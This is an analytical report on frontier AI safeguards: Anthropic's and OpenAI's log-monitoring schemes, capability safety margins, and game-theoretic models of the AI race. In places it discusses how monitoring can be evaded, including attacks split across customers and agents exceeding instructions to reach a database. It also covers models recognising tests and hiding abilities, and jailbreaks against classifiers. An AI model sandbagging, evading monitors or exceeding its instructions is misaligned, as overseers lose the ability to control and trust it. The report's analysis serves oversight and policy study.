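In late November, Anthropic was still temporarily offering zero data retention to eligible customers for their internal business applications, and had extended the offer to Fable 5.2. Some companies that build products on Claude can offer it to their own business customers. Anthropic says it may change or withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse.

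### How the two systems work

If a bank employee sends Fable 5.2 a request under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, classifiers screen it as it arrives, as they do for everyone. The prompt and answer then go into the bank's own cloud account, encrypted with the bank's keys, and neither Anthropic nor its cloud partner keeps a copy after the transfer.

Automated software reads a rolling window of these records. It looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs that someone is using stolen credentials. It can also catch an AI agent that exceeds its instructions, for example by exploiting a flaw to get into an internal database. When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates an alert file, which the bank's security team can collect from its storage and feed into its usual monitoring tools. The file contains no prompts or answers, so the team has to look up the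 conversations in the bank's own records and decide what to do. (Anthropic calls the file a "Safety Case", but it has nothing to do with the structured safety arguments of the same name.)

Private Safety Processing works similarly until the software finds something. OpenAI then receives a short signal giving the type and severity of the activity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The customer receives the full alert. A customer who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can appeal and choose to share the relevant conversations.

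| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Location of the records | The customer's cloud account | The customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's servers |
| Holder of the encryption keys | The customer | The customer |
| What the software reads | Prompts and answers across sessions and accounts | Prompts and answers across related interactions |
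| What the customer receives | An alert file without the conversations | A full alert |
| What the developer receives | Nothing specified in the announcement | The type and severity of the activity |
| Who can read a flagged conversation | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, and OpenAI's if the customer shares it |

Anthropic offers customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review as separate options. It doesn't charge for any of them, but the customer's cloud provider bills for storing and moving the data.

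These systems offer less privacy than they may seem to, because even if a developer's employees can't see a conversation, its software can. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that the software must decrypt a conversation to scan it, wherever the conversation is stored. When the two companies announced their plans, neither had published an independent audit or the criteria its software would use to judge activity unsafe. OpenAI has since produced a technical white paper.

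### What a developer loses without the logs

When Anthropic holds the logs, its approved reviewers can read flagged conversations, and the company can keep flagged material for up to two years. A skilled investigator can notice that an odd request resembles one a different customer made last week, or recognise a technique that no classifier has been trained to find. Under the new system, Anthropic depends on its software and on what customers decide to tell it.

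Attacks that involve several customers may be the hardest to catch. An intruder with stolen accounts at three banks could send a third of the work through each, so no bank's records would contain enough to raise an alarm. Anthropic says its software can correlate activity across accounts, but it is unclear from its announcement whether this includes accounts at different companies. Linking such accounts could be harder on Amazon's Bedrock service and Google's equivalent, where the cloud provider runs the safeguards and keeps all the data in its own environment.

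The customer also becomes responsible for acting on alerts. This should work well when an outsider has stolen an employee's password, since the bank wants to stop the thief as much as Anthropic does. It works badly if the person misusing the model is the one who reads the alerts, or if an intruder has enough control over the bank's cloud account to delete them. OpenAI's design offers more protection in those cases because OpenAI gets its own signal and can suspend an account without waiting for the customer.

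Customer-held logs can also make it harder for a developer to argue that its model is safe. A clean record is good evidence only if the developer would probably have heard about any harm. These logs raise the chance that someone will notice an attack, but if the alerts go only to the customer, Anthropic may not learn how many there were or how many were real. OpenAI can at least count its signals by type and severity. Either company could recover some of the evidence by asking customers to report confirmed cases with the details removed.

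These losses came with some gains. A bank's security staff know which of its teams are supposed to be probing its software for flaws, so they can dismiss a false alarm that would puzzle an outsider. Many customers also told Anthropic that strict rules govern who may see certain material, such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports. Without customer-held logs, these customers would probably have had no review at all or used an older model.

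### Did the rule drive customers away?

The best public evidence is Ramp's August letter, which reported how businesses used Fable 5 in roughly the month after its return. Use is measured in tokens, the fragments of text that AI developers charge for.

| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens bought from its developer | 6% | 25% |
| Share of spending on its developer's models | 11.4% | 23% |
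| Price relative to the other model | About double | About half |

Fable 5 sold less well than OpenAI's flagship, Sol, but the percentages exaggerate the difference because each is a share of spending on that company's models alone. Ramp found that businesses spent about 75% as much on Fable 5 as on Sol in July. If the shares cover the same period, businesses in the sample spent about one and a half times as much on Anthropic's models overall as on OpenAI's.

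Price is an obvious explanation. Anthropic's flagship, Fable 5, brought in 11.4% of the money from 6% of the tokens, so each token cost about twice as much as the average for Anthropic's other models. By the same calculation, OpenAI's flagship, Sol, cost about 10% less per token than the average for OpenAI's other models. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, concluded in the letter that Fable's extra performance was not worth its price to most businesses.

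*Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* reports that Kharazian also blames data retention rules for hampering adoption, but it wrongly attributes the rules to the Trump administration. Anthropic set them itself, and they came into force three days before the government's order. Kharazian may well be right about the effect anyway, since customers who dislike the rules will do so regardless of who wrote them.

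The government block probably had a smaller effect on these figures, because they describe a period when Fable 5 was back on sale. It could still have made buyers nervous about relying on a model that had suddenly become unavailable. Anthropic had also added cybersecurity safeguards to get the order lifted, and some users then complained about restrictions on routine coding. Officials had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

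The popular alternatives to Fable 5 differed from it in both price and retention rules, so it is hard to tell how much each difference mattered to customers. Anthropic's Opus 5, released in late July, soon overtook Fable 5 in business spending. It was cheaper, and it was also missing from Anthropic's list of models with mandatory retention, so a hospital with a zero-data-retention (ZDR) contract could use it without changing anything.

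Some companies that rejected Fable 5 over data retention may have stayed with Anthropic by using Opus 5 or the older Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 took 28% of business spending on Anthropic's models in July, according to Ramp figures that the programmer and blogger Willison reproduces. Anthropic would then have lost only the difference in price. For safety, this is much better than a move to a rival's model as capable as Fable 5, because the customer escapes review across requests only with a model that Anthropic judged not to need it.

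The rule did not visibly reduce Anthropic's overall share of customers. In July, the first full month in which businesses could buy Fable 5 under the rule, the share of US businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.1 percentage points to 43.5%, while OpenAI's rose by 0.23 points to 39.7%. Both shares grew more slowly in August, Anthropic's by 0.34 points and OpenAI's by 0.09.

These figures rule out a mass departure, but they could easily miss a smaller one. A bank that moved only its most sensitive work to OpenAI would still count as a customer of Anthropic. Ramp's count also gives a ten-person start-up the same weight as a large bank, and its token data come from a sample that leans towards technology firms. The data may be least informative about banks, hospitals and law firms, which are the customers most likely to insist on ZDR and so were most affected by the rule.

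Sales after 1 September would be a better test, because eligible customers could then use Fable 5 without retention. If the retention rule had been the main obstacle, their use should have risen quickly. Ramp's September letter has no separate figure for Fable 5, but it reports that frontier models as a group (Opus, Fable and Sol) had fallen to 45% of tokens, from a peak of 53% in August. Ramp had heard from businesses that were making cheaper models the default for their staff. This slightly favours the price explanation, but customers had only had days or weeks to respond to the new terms, and the rule had never applied to Opus or Sol. Both developers had also cut prices by then, which will make later figures harder to interpret.

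### Was OpenAI less careful?

If the customers who left Anthropic went to a provider that was just as careful, the rule did little harm by driving them away. OpenAI was less strict on this one safeguard in the summer of 2026. It let customers with zero data retention (ZDR) use GPT-5.6 Sol, and its systems checked each interaction separately. Private Safety Processing was still in testing.

But ZDR at OpenAI has limits. Customers need approval to get it, which keeps out an attacker who just opens an account. It does not cover some services that must store data to work, including the hosted agents service. Whatever the customer's contract says, OpenAI also keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material and has staff review them.

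OpenAI has also reserved the right to withdraw zero data retention (ZDR) from particular customers for particular models, after telling them in writing. It can do this in two ways. Under Private Retention, OpenAI stores the customer's content in encrypted form and lets only software examine it, unless the law requires a person to. Under Safety Retention, which OpenAI can impose if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, staff may read content that its classifiers have flagged.

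The two companies' powers were more similar than their announcements suggested. Anthropic began by monitoring everyone who used its strongest models, while OpenAI could choose to monitor a customer it had reason to worry about. OpenAI's approach is less intrusive, but it has to suspect the right customer first, which is hard if each request looks harmless. The power to withdraw zero data retention (ZDR) is most useful once something else, such as a police tip or a pattern in the billing records, has given OpenAI reason to suspect an account.

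Data retention is also only one part of AI safety. The week OpenAI promised to keep ZDR, it also said it had paused some work on training new models because of safety concerns, while Anthropic said it saw no need to pause. A customer who switched from Anthropic to OpenAI that week would have moved to a company that was less strict about keeping logs but, at least for the moment, more cautious about training.

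Someone who steals a bank's credentials doesn't choose which model the bank uses, so the earlier calculation for ordinary users fits this case better than the one for misusers who choose their model. Anthropic's rule could therefore have lowered total harm even if some customers left for a laxer rival.

### Did competition produce a better safeguard?

On an optimistic reading, the market worked. Anthropic identified a real danger and imposed a burdensome safeguard, customers complained, and within six months both companies had a less burdensome safeguard that more customers would accept.

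Suppose attackers steal credentials from 10 businesses with zero-data-retention (ZDR) contracts in a year and use each set for one attack. Screening single requests stops 4 of the 10 attacks, reviewing logs held by the developer stops 8, and reviewing logs held by the customer stops 7. These figures are invented, since neither company has published real ones.

With ordinary ZDR everywhere, six attacks succeed. Suppose the developer insists on holding the logs, and half the businesses agree while the other half take their ZDR contracts to an equally capable rival. One attack succeeds in the first group and three in the second, four in total. If every business instead accepts customer-held logs, only three succeed. The weaker safeguard prevents more attacks here because it covers every business. The stricter rule would do better only if more than three quarters of the businesses accepted it.

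The answer changes if the businesses that refuse stay with the same developer and use an older model. If that model is good enough for only half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, that group suffers 1.5 successful attacks instead of 3. The stricter rule then leads to 2.5 in total, fewer than the compromise. Where the businesses went therefore matters as much as how many refused, and Opus 5's popularity makes it at least plausible that they stayed and used an older model.

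It is also unclear how much competition between the two developers contributed to Anthropic's change. CX Today presents the change as a response to complaints from businesses, and notes that it followed OpenAI's announcement. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a security group for large financial institutions had spent months working with Anthropic on the design. They must have started well before 19 August. Anthropic says it consulted more than 100 customers in all, including every US bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system. Customers like these can bargain with a supplier directly, though they have more bargaining power when a rival offers ZDR.

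Anthropic's rule may also have influenced OpenAI. Forlini writes that OpenAI saw an opening to win customers after the rule, and OpenAI presented Private Safety Processing as a way to avoid imposing such a rule itself. Without Anthropic's example, OpenAI might have kept screening requests one at a time for longer. If so, a restriction that lasted less than three months helped improve a competitor's monitoring, a benefit that would not show up in a count of Anthropic's lost customers. Anthropic cannot take all the credit, because OpenAI had evidently been working on the problem already, since its Private Retention option had an earlier name, "Eyes Off".

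Under competitive pressure, Anthropic relaxed its rule before Enterprise Frontier Safeguards was ready. From the start of September, it gave eligible customers ordinary zero data retention (ZDR), with real-time screening but no stored conversations to review. The public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards arrived twelve weeks later. Before the September change, Anthropic had enforced its original rule for twelve weeks, and Fable 5 was offline for almost three of them.

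## What does a wide capability margin cost, and how wide should it be?

A capability margin is meant to keep a developer from releasing a dangerous model by mistake. The developer holds the model back, or adds safeguards, while tests still place it some way below the capability threshold. A wider margin allows for larger errors in the tests, but it also requires the developer to act sooner, when rivals may be selling equally good models without any such precaution.

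### Why a model may be more capable than it looks

Anthropic acknowledged in its first safety policy, in September 2023, that nobody could establish the true upper limit of a model's abilities. A test shows only what the model did when asked. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may fail a weapons test by refusing questions it could answer. Testers can also get less out of a model than an attacker would. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

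A model might also recognise a test and hide what it can do. Anthropic raised this in 2023 as a problem for future models, and in its July 2026 policy it warns that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing.

A margin also has to cover improvements that users make after the test. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for these by counting a model as dangerous if someone could make it dangerous for less than 1% of its training cost.

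These errors multiply. If tests might show only half of a model's real ability, and later improvements might raise that ability by half, the model could end up three times as capable as the tests showed. The developer would then need to stop when the model's measured ability reaches a third of the threshold.

### How a margin becomes a delay

Suppose, with invented figures, that the relevant ability doubles every four months and will reach the threshold in month 12. A developer that stops at half the threshold stops in month 8, which costs it four months of progress. Stopping at a quarter costs eight months. If ability doubles every *T* months, stopping at 1/*k* of the threshold costs

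*T* × log₂ *k*

months. The developer may not have to wait that long, because it can continue once it has stronger safeguards. Suppose they will be ready in month 10.

| The developer stops at | Month it stops | Wait for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold | 12 | None |
| Half the threshold | 8 | 2 months |
| A third | 5.7 | 4.3 months |
| A quarter | 4 | 6 months |

During the six-month wait in the last row, a rival that started with equal capability and kept developing would become 2.8 times as capable. But if the careful developer had finished its safeguards by month 4, it could have kept the same margin without waiting. The delay from a margin therefore depends as much on how early the developer prepares as on how wide the margin is.

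### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

"Half the threshold" is hard to apply because nobody has a unit for the ability to help build a weapon. In 2023, Anthropic used effective compute instead. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, and effective compute also counts improvements in method. If a developer doubles its compute and finds a technique that gets the same result with half as much compute, its effective compute rises fourfold.

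Anthropic aimed to design its tests to give a warning at one sixth of the effective compute of a dangerous model. It promised to repeat them whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. If a model triggered the warning before the necessary security was in place, Anthropic would pause training.

The buffer had to be larger than the gap between tests. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60 units of effective compute, and the alarm is set at 10. A model at 9.9 units passes, and the next test comes at 39.6, above the alarm level but still well below 60, which leaves some room for training to continue during testing. With no buffer, a model at 59 units would pass, and by the next test it could be at 236, nearly four times the dangerous level.

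The length of this delay depends on the pace of progress. To illustrate a definition in its 2026 policy, Anthropic supposes that effective compute grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, a sixfold increase takes about ten months. If AI-assisted research doubled the pace, it would take about five. A buffer fixed in compute therefore leaves less time when progress speeds up, which is a problem if safeguards still take as long to build.

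Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024, saying that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict exactly how large a buffer developers should require. To set the warning threshold correctly, testers would have had to know how a model with a sixth of a dangerous model's effective compute would score, without having a dangerous model to compare it with. Anthropic also disclosed that its tests in one domain had never been explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer. It had relied on observation and rough predictions, and thought the risk was minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew.

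Anthropic replaced the number with a requirement to argue that a model was "sufficiently far" below each threshold and to forecast informally how much the model might improve before the next full round of tests. If the company could not make that argument, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's reason for dropping the number is sound as far as it goes, since a precise figure that nobody can measure gives false comfort. But uncertainty about the right buffer is no reason for a smaller one, and if anything it favours a larger one. The new rule could be stricter than the old one, because doubt now counted against the model. It could also be looser, because the chief executive and one designated officer decided what counted as "sufficiently far". (In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy again and gave up its unilateral promise to pause.)

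### Adding safeguards before the evidence is in

Anthropic soon applied the rule about doubt. In May 2025, it had not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so it released the model with the stricter protections mentioned earlier.

Anthropic had judged that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the protections, but thought that later models might. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company began preparing them in advance. Classifiers screened requests and answers for a narrow class of weapons information, and the company paid outsiders to find ways past them. More than 100 security controls protected the weights. One limited how fast data could leave the company's systems, so that a thief would need a long time to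 copy out files as large as a model's weights. Anthropic kept the option of relaxing the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

OpenAI did something similar in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks with tools and outside data. OpenAI treated the agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. According to Fortune (2025), the safeguards included refusing requests that might help someone make a biological weapon and flagging suspicious ones for experts to review. OpenAI then took the same precaution with GPT-5.

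The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised this in *Risky Business* as an example for other developers. But early activation is only as useful as the safeguards activated, and *ChatGPT Agent*, an analysis of the launch, is more sceptical about security. It argues that OpenAI's standard is so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it.

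It also leaves the model's status unclear. In a comment on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, one reader asked how a model that has reached a level differs from one that the company treats as if it had. It makes no difference to customers, because the same classifiers run either way. But a company's other promises may depend on whether the model has reached the level. In 2023, for example, Anthropic promised to define the warning signs for the next level of danger before training a model at this one. It withdrew that promise in March 2025, two months before releasing Opus 4.

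### Giving the strongest version to fewer people

A developer can also keep a margin for the public while letting selected users go beyond it. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed for this. Its example was biology skills that might help cancer researchers but would be dangerous in general use.

The Mythos models are the largest test of the idea so far. When Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026, it said wider access would depend on building good enough safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) illustrates the risk with a test in which Mythos took just 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows.

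Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed in June. They are the same underlying model, but Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards in Mythos 5 for approved partners. It also planned to let a small number of biologists use a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones still on. A vaccine researcher doesn't need the model's hacking abilities, so keeping the cybersecurity safeguards on is a sensible way to limit the damage if someone steals the researcher's account.

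The public therefore waited about two months for a model of this strength, while the defenders had access immediately. The restriction shut out people who had a good reason to use the full model but weren't on the list, such as independent security researchers. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic was working on a more standard way to apply for Mythos 5, but Axios reported that there was no clear timeline. OpenAI also reserves unrestricted access to its models with strong cyber abilities for vetted researchers and for government and corporate partners.

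Anthropic's 2023 policy distinguished the risks of letting people use a model from the risks of possessing it, such as theft of the weights or the model escaping during internal use. Stopping training early reduces both kinds of risk, but vetting users reduces only the first, so a developer that relies on vetting needs much better security.

### What the safeguards cost

Anthropic said in 2025 that Opus 4's classifiers added only "moderate" computing costs, but didn't give a figure. OpenAI's newer monitoring adds about 20% for its most capable models, but it does a different job, so the two are hard to compare. Safety measures also require staff. In 2024, Anthropic expected that the security standard it later applied to Opus 4 would require roughly 5–10% of its employees to work on security or something close to it.

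Anthropic found that a three-month testing schedule pushed its teams to run tests often instead of improving them, so it extended the interval to six months. A developer that tests more often to narrow its margin may therefore end up with worse tests, which is a reason to widen the margin again.

Customers mostly notice the blocked requests. At launch, fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions triggered a classifier. In those sessions, customers got an answer from the older Opus 4.8 and a notice about the switch. Anthropic said it had tuned the classifiers cautiously to release the model sooner, and that it hoped to narrow them.

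Most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8, including harmless ones. This keeps the margin wide in those two subjects and narrow elsewhere, which gives up far less than holding back the whole model.

By a rough calculation, if 5% of sessions fall back to an older model for a year, users lose about as much as if everyone had to use the older model for 18 days. Stopping at half the threshold in the invented example sets everyone back four months. The gap is large, though the comparison treats all sessions as equally valuable and leaves out customers who object to something else about the safeguards, such as Anthropic's data retention rule.

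The cheaper option is only better if the safeguards work. Before the launch, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets past the safeguards across many requests, and found none. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one during brief testing. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough to develop that it can catch attackers before they succeed.

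### What the EU Code requires

A safety margin is now part of an official European standard. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the European Commission released its Code of Practice on 10 July 2025 to give developers a voluntary way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. One chapter covers severe risks from the most advanced models.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text. Companies that sign must define measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one level that the model hasn't reached. When they decide whether the risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin that is "appropriate" and takes account of three kinds of uncertainty:

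- The model or other sources of risk may change, for instance because the model becomes more capable after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, for instance because testers failed to bring out the model's full ability or because similar assessments have been inaccurate before.
- The safeguards may fail, for instance because someone gets round them or switches them off.

The Code doesn't specify a number for the margin, which is understandable given that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds a notable lack of stable scientific consensus in the field. But without a number, two companies could sign the Code and keep very different margins.

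The margin applies to risk as well as ability. A developer whose model is close to a dangerous level of ability may still pass if its safeguards are strong enough and it allows for the chance that they fail. The Code lists staged access for vetted users as an example of a safeguard, so an arrangement like the one for Mythos 5 could count.

Companies must explain their margins to the EU's AI Office in a report on each model, and describe the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate their reasoning. They may go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. If they can foresee the risk soon becoming unacceptable, they must act before continuing, for example by adding safeguards or restricting sales.

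### How wide?

Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a 60% chance that a model's real ability matches its test results, a 30% chance that it is twice as high and a 10% chance that it is four times as high. A developer that continues until test results reach the threshold has a 40% chance of crossing it without knowing. If it stops when results are just below half the threshold, the chance falls to 10%, and just below a quarter it falls to zero. If ability doubles every four months, the first four months of delay remove 30 percentage points of risk and the next four remove only 10. Those last 10 points may still be worth the wait if the harm is a pandemic.

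The basic case against a narrow margin is that it works only when the tests are accurate, and if they aren't, the developer usually finds out after the model is in use.

The case against a wide margin is that people may not stick to it. A manager who admits that a model is close to the threshold may have to give up eight months of sales, and so may be tempted to decide that the test was too strict. Suppose the company with the quarter margin does this one time in four and goes right up to the threshold. Its chance of crossing without knowing is then a quarter of 40%, or 10%. A company that always keeps to the half margin takes the same risk but loses only four months on average, instead of six.

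Anthropic's record is consistent with this worry but does not settle the matter. The 2023 policy let the company design new tests if an alarm proved too conservative. In October 2024, along with dropping the sixfold buffer, Anthropic stopped treating early signs that a model could copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. Those signs would now lead to more testing and faster preparation. The company said it no longer thought those abilities, at the level it had first chosen, called for the stronger standard. That may be right. A developer that learns its threshold was too low should raise it, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it is correcting a mistake or making excuses.

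The temptation is weaker when reaching the margin is less disruptive. Anthropic and OpenAI both acted on incomplete evidence in 2025, when they had to add classifiers but could still release their models. A few cases can't prove that they acted because the disruption was small, but they suggest using more than one margin. A developer could switch on targeted safeguards at a quarter of the threshold, when a mistake would do little harm, and stop training at half the threshold if those safeguards or its security are still not good enough. If it plans to publish the weights, it should leave more room at both points.

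Developers should base the width of the margin on how far past assessments were wrong, as the EU Code hints when it mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments. If later testing has sometimes found twice the ability that the first tests found, a developer should accept at least a twofold margin. Developers would also find it harder to explain away an unwelcome result if they wrote down in advance what would count as a false alarm.

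Past mistakes are a poor guide if a model deliberately hides its abilities, because the gap between measured and real ability could be any size. Some thresholds are becoming hard to judge even without deception. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. It also published a report on the risk that the model would commit sabotage, so that its case for safety did not rest on that judgement alone.

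## Does restraint by one developer make the AI race safer?

When one developer slows down, its rivals may feel less pressure to hurry and take more care. They may also press on and win with a model built with less care. Researchers have built formal models of this choice. In February 2026, Anthropic relied on the second, more pessimistic view when it dropped its promise to pause alone.

### A race that rewards cutting corners

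In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, with every value between 0 and *μ* equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

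A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 − *e* if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*. Each extra win is worth *se*, because the team gets the safe AI that a rival would have built. But the cut also makes disaster more likely by ε in the races the team would have won anyway, which is one in *n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which gives

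*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If this comes to more than 1, they choose complete safety. With two hostile teams (*e* = 1) and *μ* = 1.5, each chooses *s* = 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25%. Formulas in the paper give the chance for other cases, all with *μ* = 1.5:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
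| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here because each team wins less often, so it has less to lose by making its own AI riskier. Hostility adds to the danger by raising the value of beating a rival. Information does too, because a team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

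These results depend on how much a team gains by cutting corners. When *μ* is large, skill decides most races and cutting corners helps little. Adding teams can then lower the risk, if each team knows only its own capability. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team seldom beats four others.

### If one team holds back

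Armstrong and colleagues let every team choose its safety level freely, but their rules also imply what happens when one team commits to a level. In the case of the two hostile teams that know nothing about capabilities, one team announces a safety level and keeps to it, or leaves the race. The table gives the chance of disaster if the rival responds in its own interest, and if it sticks to a low safety level whatever the careful team does.

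| The careful team | Rival responds | Rival stays at *s* = 0.5 | Rival stays at *s* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the race | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| Stays, with complete safety | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| Stays, with *s* = 0.7 | 28% | 42% | 69% |

A rival that responds to one team's restraint becomes more careful too, because it no longer has to cut corners to keep up. The restraint then reduces the risk from 25% to 5%, and the team that showed it also does better than it would have in the original race. But that team could do even better by breaking its promise once the rival had relaxed, so the rival has to believe the promise.

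If a rival won't change its behaviour, leaving the race is the worst option. If that rival is very reckless, the careful team minimises the total risk by skipping a few safety measures, because it then wins more often. This is close to Anthropic's argument, though the total risk is only two percentage points lower than if the team took every precaution.

The model leaves out a good deal. In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, so a careful team that loses has no influence. A real developer that pauses for six weeks is still in the race and can resume if its rivals misbehave.

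### When developers can watch each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down their AI development at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and when the more advanced firm's capabilities get ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

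If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader pauses once it is some distance ahead, until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can persist, and the outcome depends largely on what each firm expects the other to do.

A disaster risk that counts as "low" in the model may still be alarming. Suppose that a full-speed race would raise both firms' profits by 20% a year, that safety research moves at half the speed of the race, and that the risk is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety research. The model's formulas then imply that the firms earn more by slowing down together only if racing carries a disaster risk above about 10% a year. Firms in the model count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the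 harm to everyone else.

In this model, firms are less tempted to cheat when they can see each other's progress, which is the opposite of what happens in the 2013 model. A firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so it has more to gain from cheating. Armstrong's teams choose once and can't punish anyone, so knowing that a rival is close only pushes them to take more risk. The model with repeated choices seems more realistic for developers that release new AI systems every few months.

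Fudenberg and Koh also find that a firm can benefit from pausing alone, because its rival's own wish to avoid disaster limits how bad the outcome can get. But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that an AI catastrophe would also hit the company that waited. This makes waiting less useful than it is for ordinary investors, who can usually avoid the loss from an expensive mistake by delaying.

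The gain from racing depends heavily on how strongly effort affects the outcome. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a player that races lowers its safety level from 1 to 0.85 to improve its chance of winning. When two players are equal and technological uncertainty is low (0.15 in the paper's units), being the only one to race raises that chance from 50% to 73%. With ten times the uncertainty, the chance rises only to 52%. Racing is also less attractive if coming second to a safe winner is nearly as good as winning.

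Other work studies the trade-off between safety and performance more directly. Fudenberg and Koh cite a 2022 model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe of a race to use a risky technology, in which waiting allows more learning. Delay has no such benefit in Armstrong's model. They also cite Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024), who study how uncertainty about rivals' abilities affects spending on safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) that splitting the industry among more developers shifts its resources towards speed.

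*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common view that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. One of its reasons is that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If that's right, a developer can't treat its rivals' speed as fixed when it decides its own.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause, even if no other developer did. But a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a rival went ahead with such a model without equivalent ones.

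Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, divides the old promises into two groups. Anthropic still commits to some safeguards whatever others do, including the protections against chemical and biological weapons that it introduced with Claude Opus 4. The more demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop a state from stealing the weights, are now recommendations for the whole industry. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it might lower if rivals had weaker ones, and now starts from weaker safeguards that it will raise if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

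Besides the argument about careless rivals, Anthropic gave three practical reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model was safe or dangerous, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The US government had shown little interest in safety rules. Some of the safeguards Anthropic expected to need were probably beyond what any single company could achieve. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that meeting its highest security level was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

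Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argues that if admitting a model has crossed a threshold means stopping for years, staff are under pressure to conclude that it hasn't. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to have security that could withstand state attackers by then without something close to a pause. He thinks a safety policy works best when its targets are ambitious but achievable. He credits the old policy with pushing many teams at Anthropic to work together on blocking requests for help with weapons, a goal they could reach.

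Karnofsky thinks it could be right for one developer to pause alone in some circumstances, but he doubts that anyone can describe them well enough in advance to make a binding rule. He also doubts that the prisoner's dilemma fits, because he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. Such a company is the rival in the table that won't change. Karnofsky works for Anthropic, which benefits from his conclusion, but outsiders can check his claim about rivals against what those companies do.

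Critics reply that the promise was weak from the start because the company could rewrite it. Some say they had relied on Anthropic employees telling them the policy was binding. In the 2013 model, a rival becomes more careful only if it believes the other team will stay careful. That suggests why the criticism matters, because Anthropic has made its future promises harder to believe.

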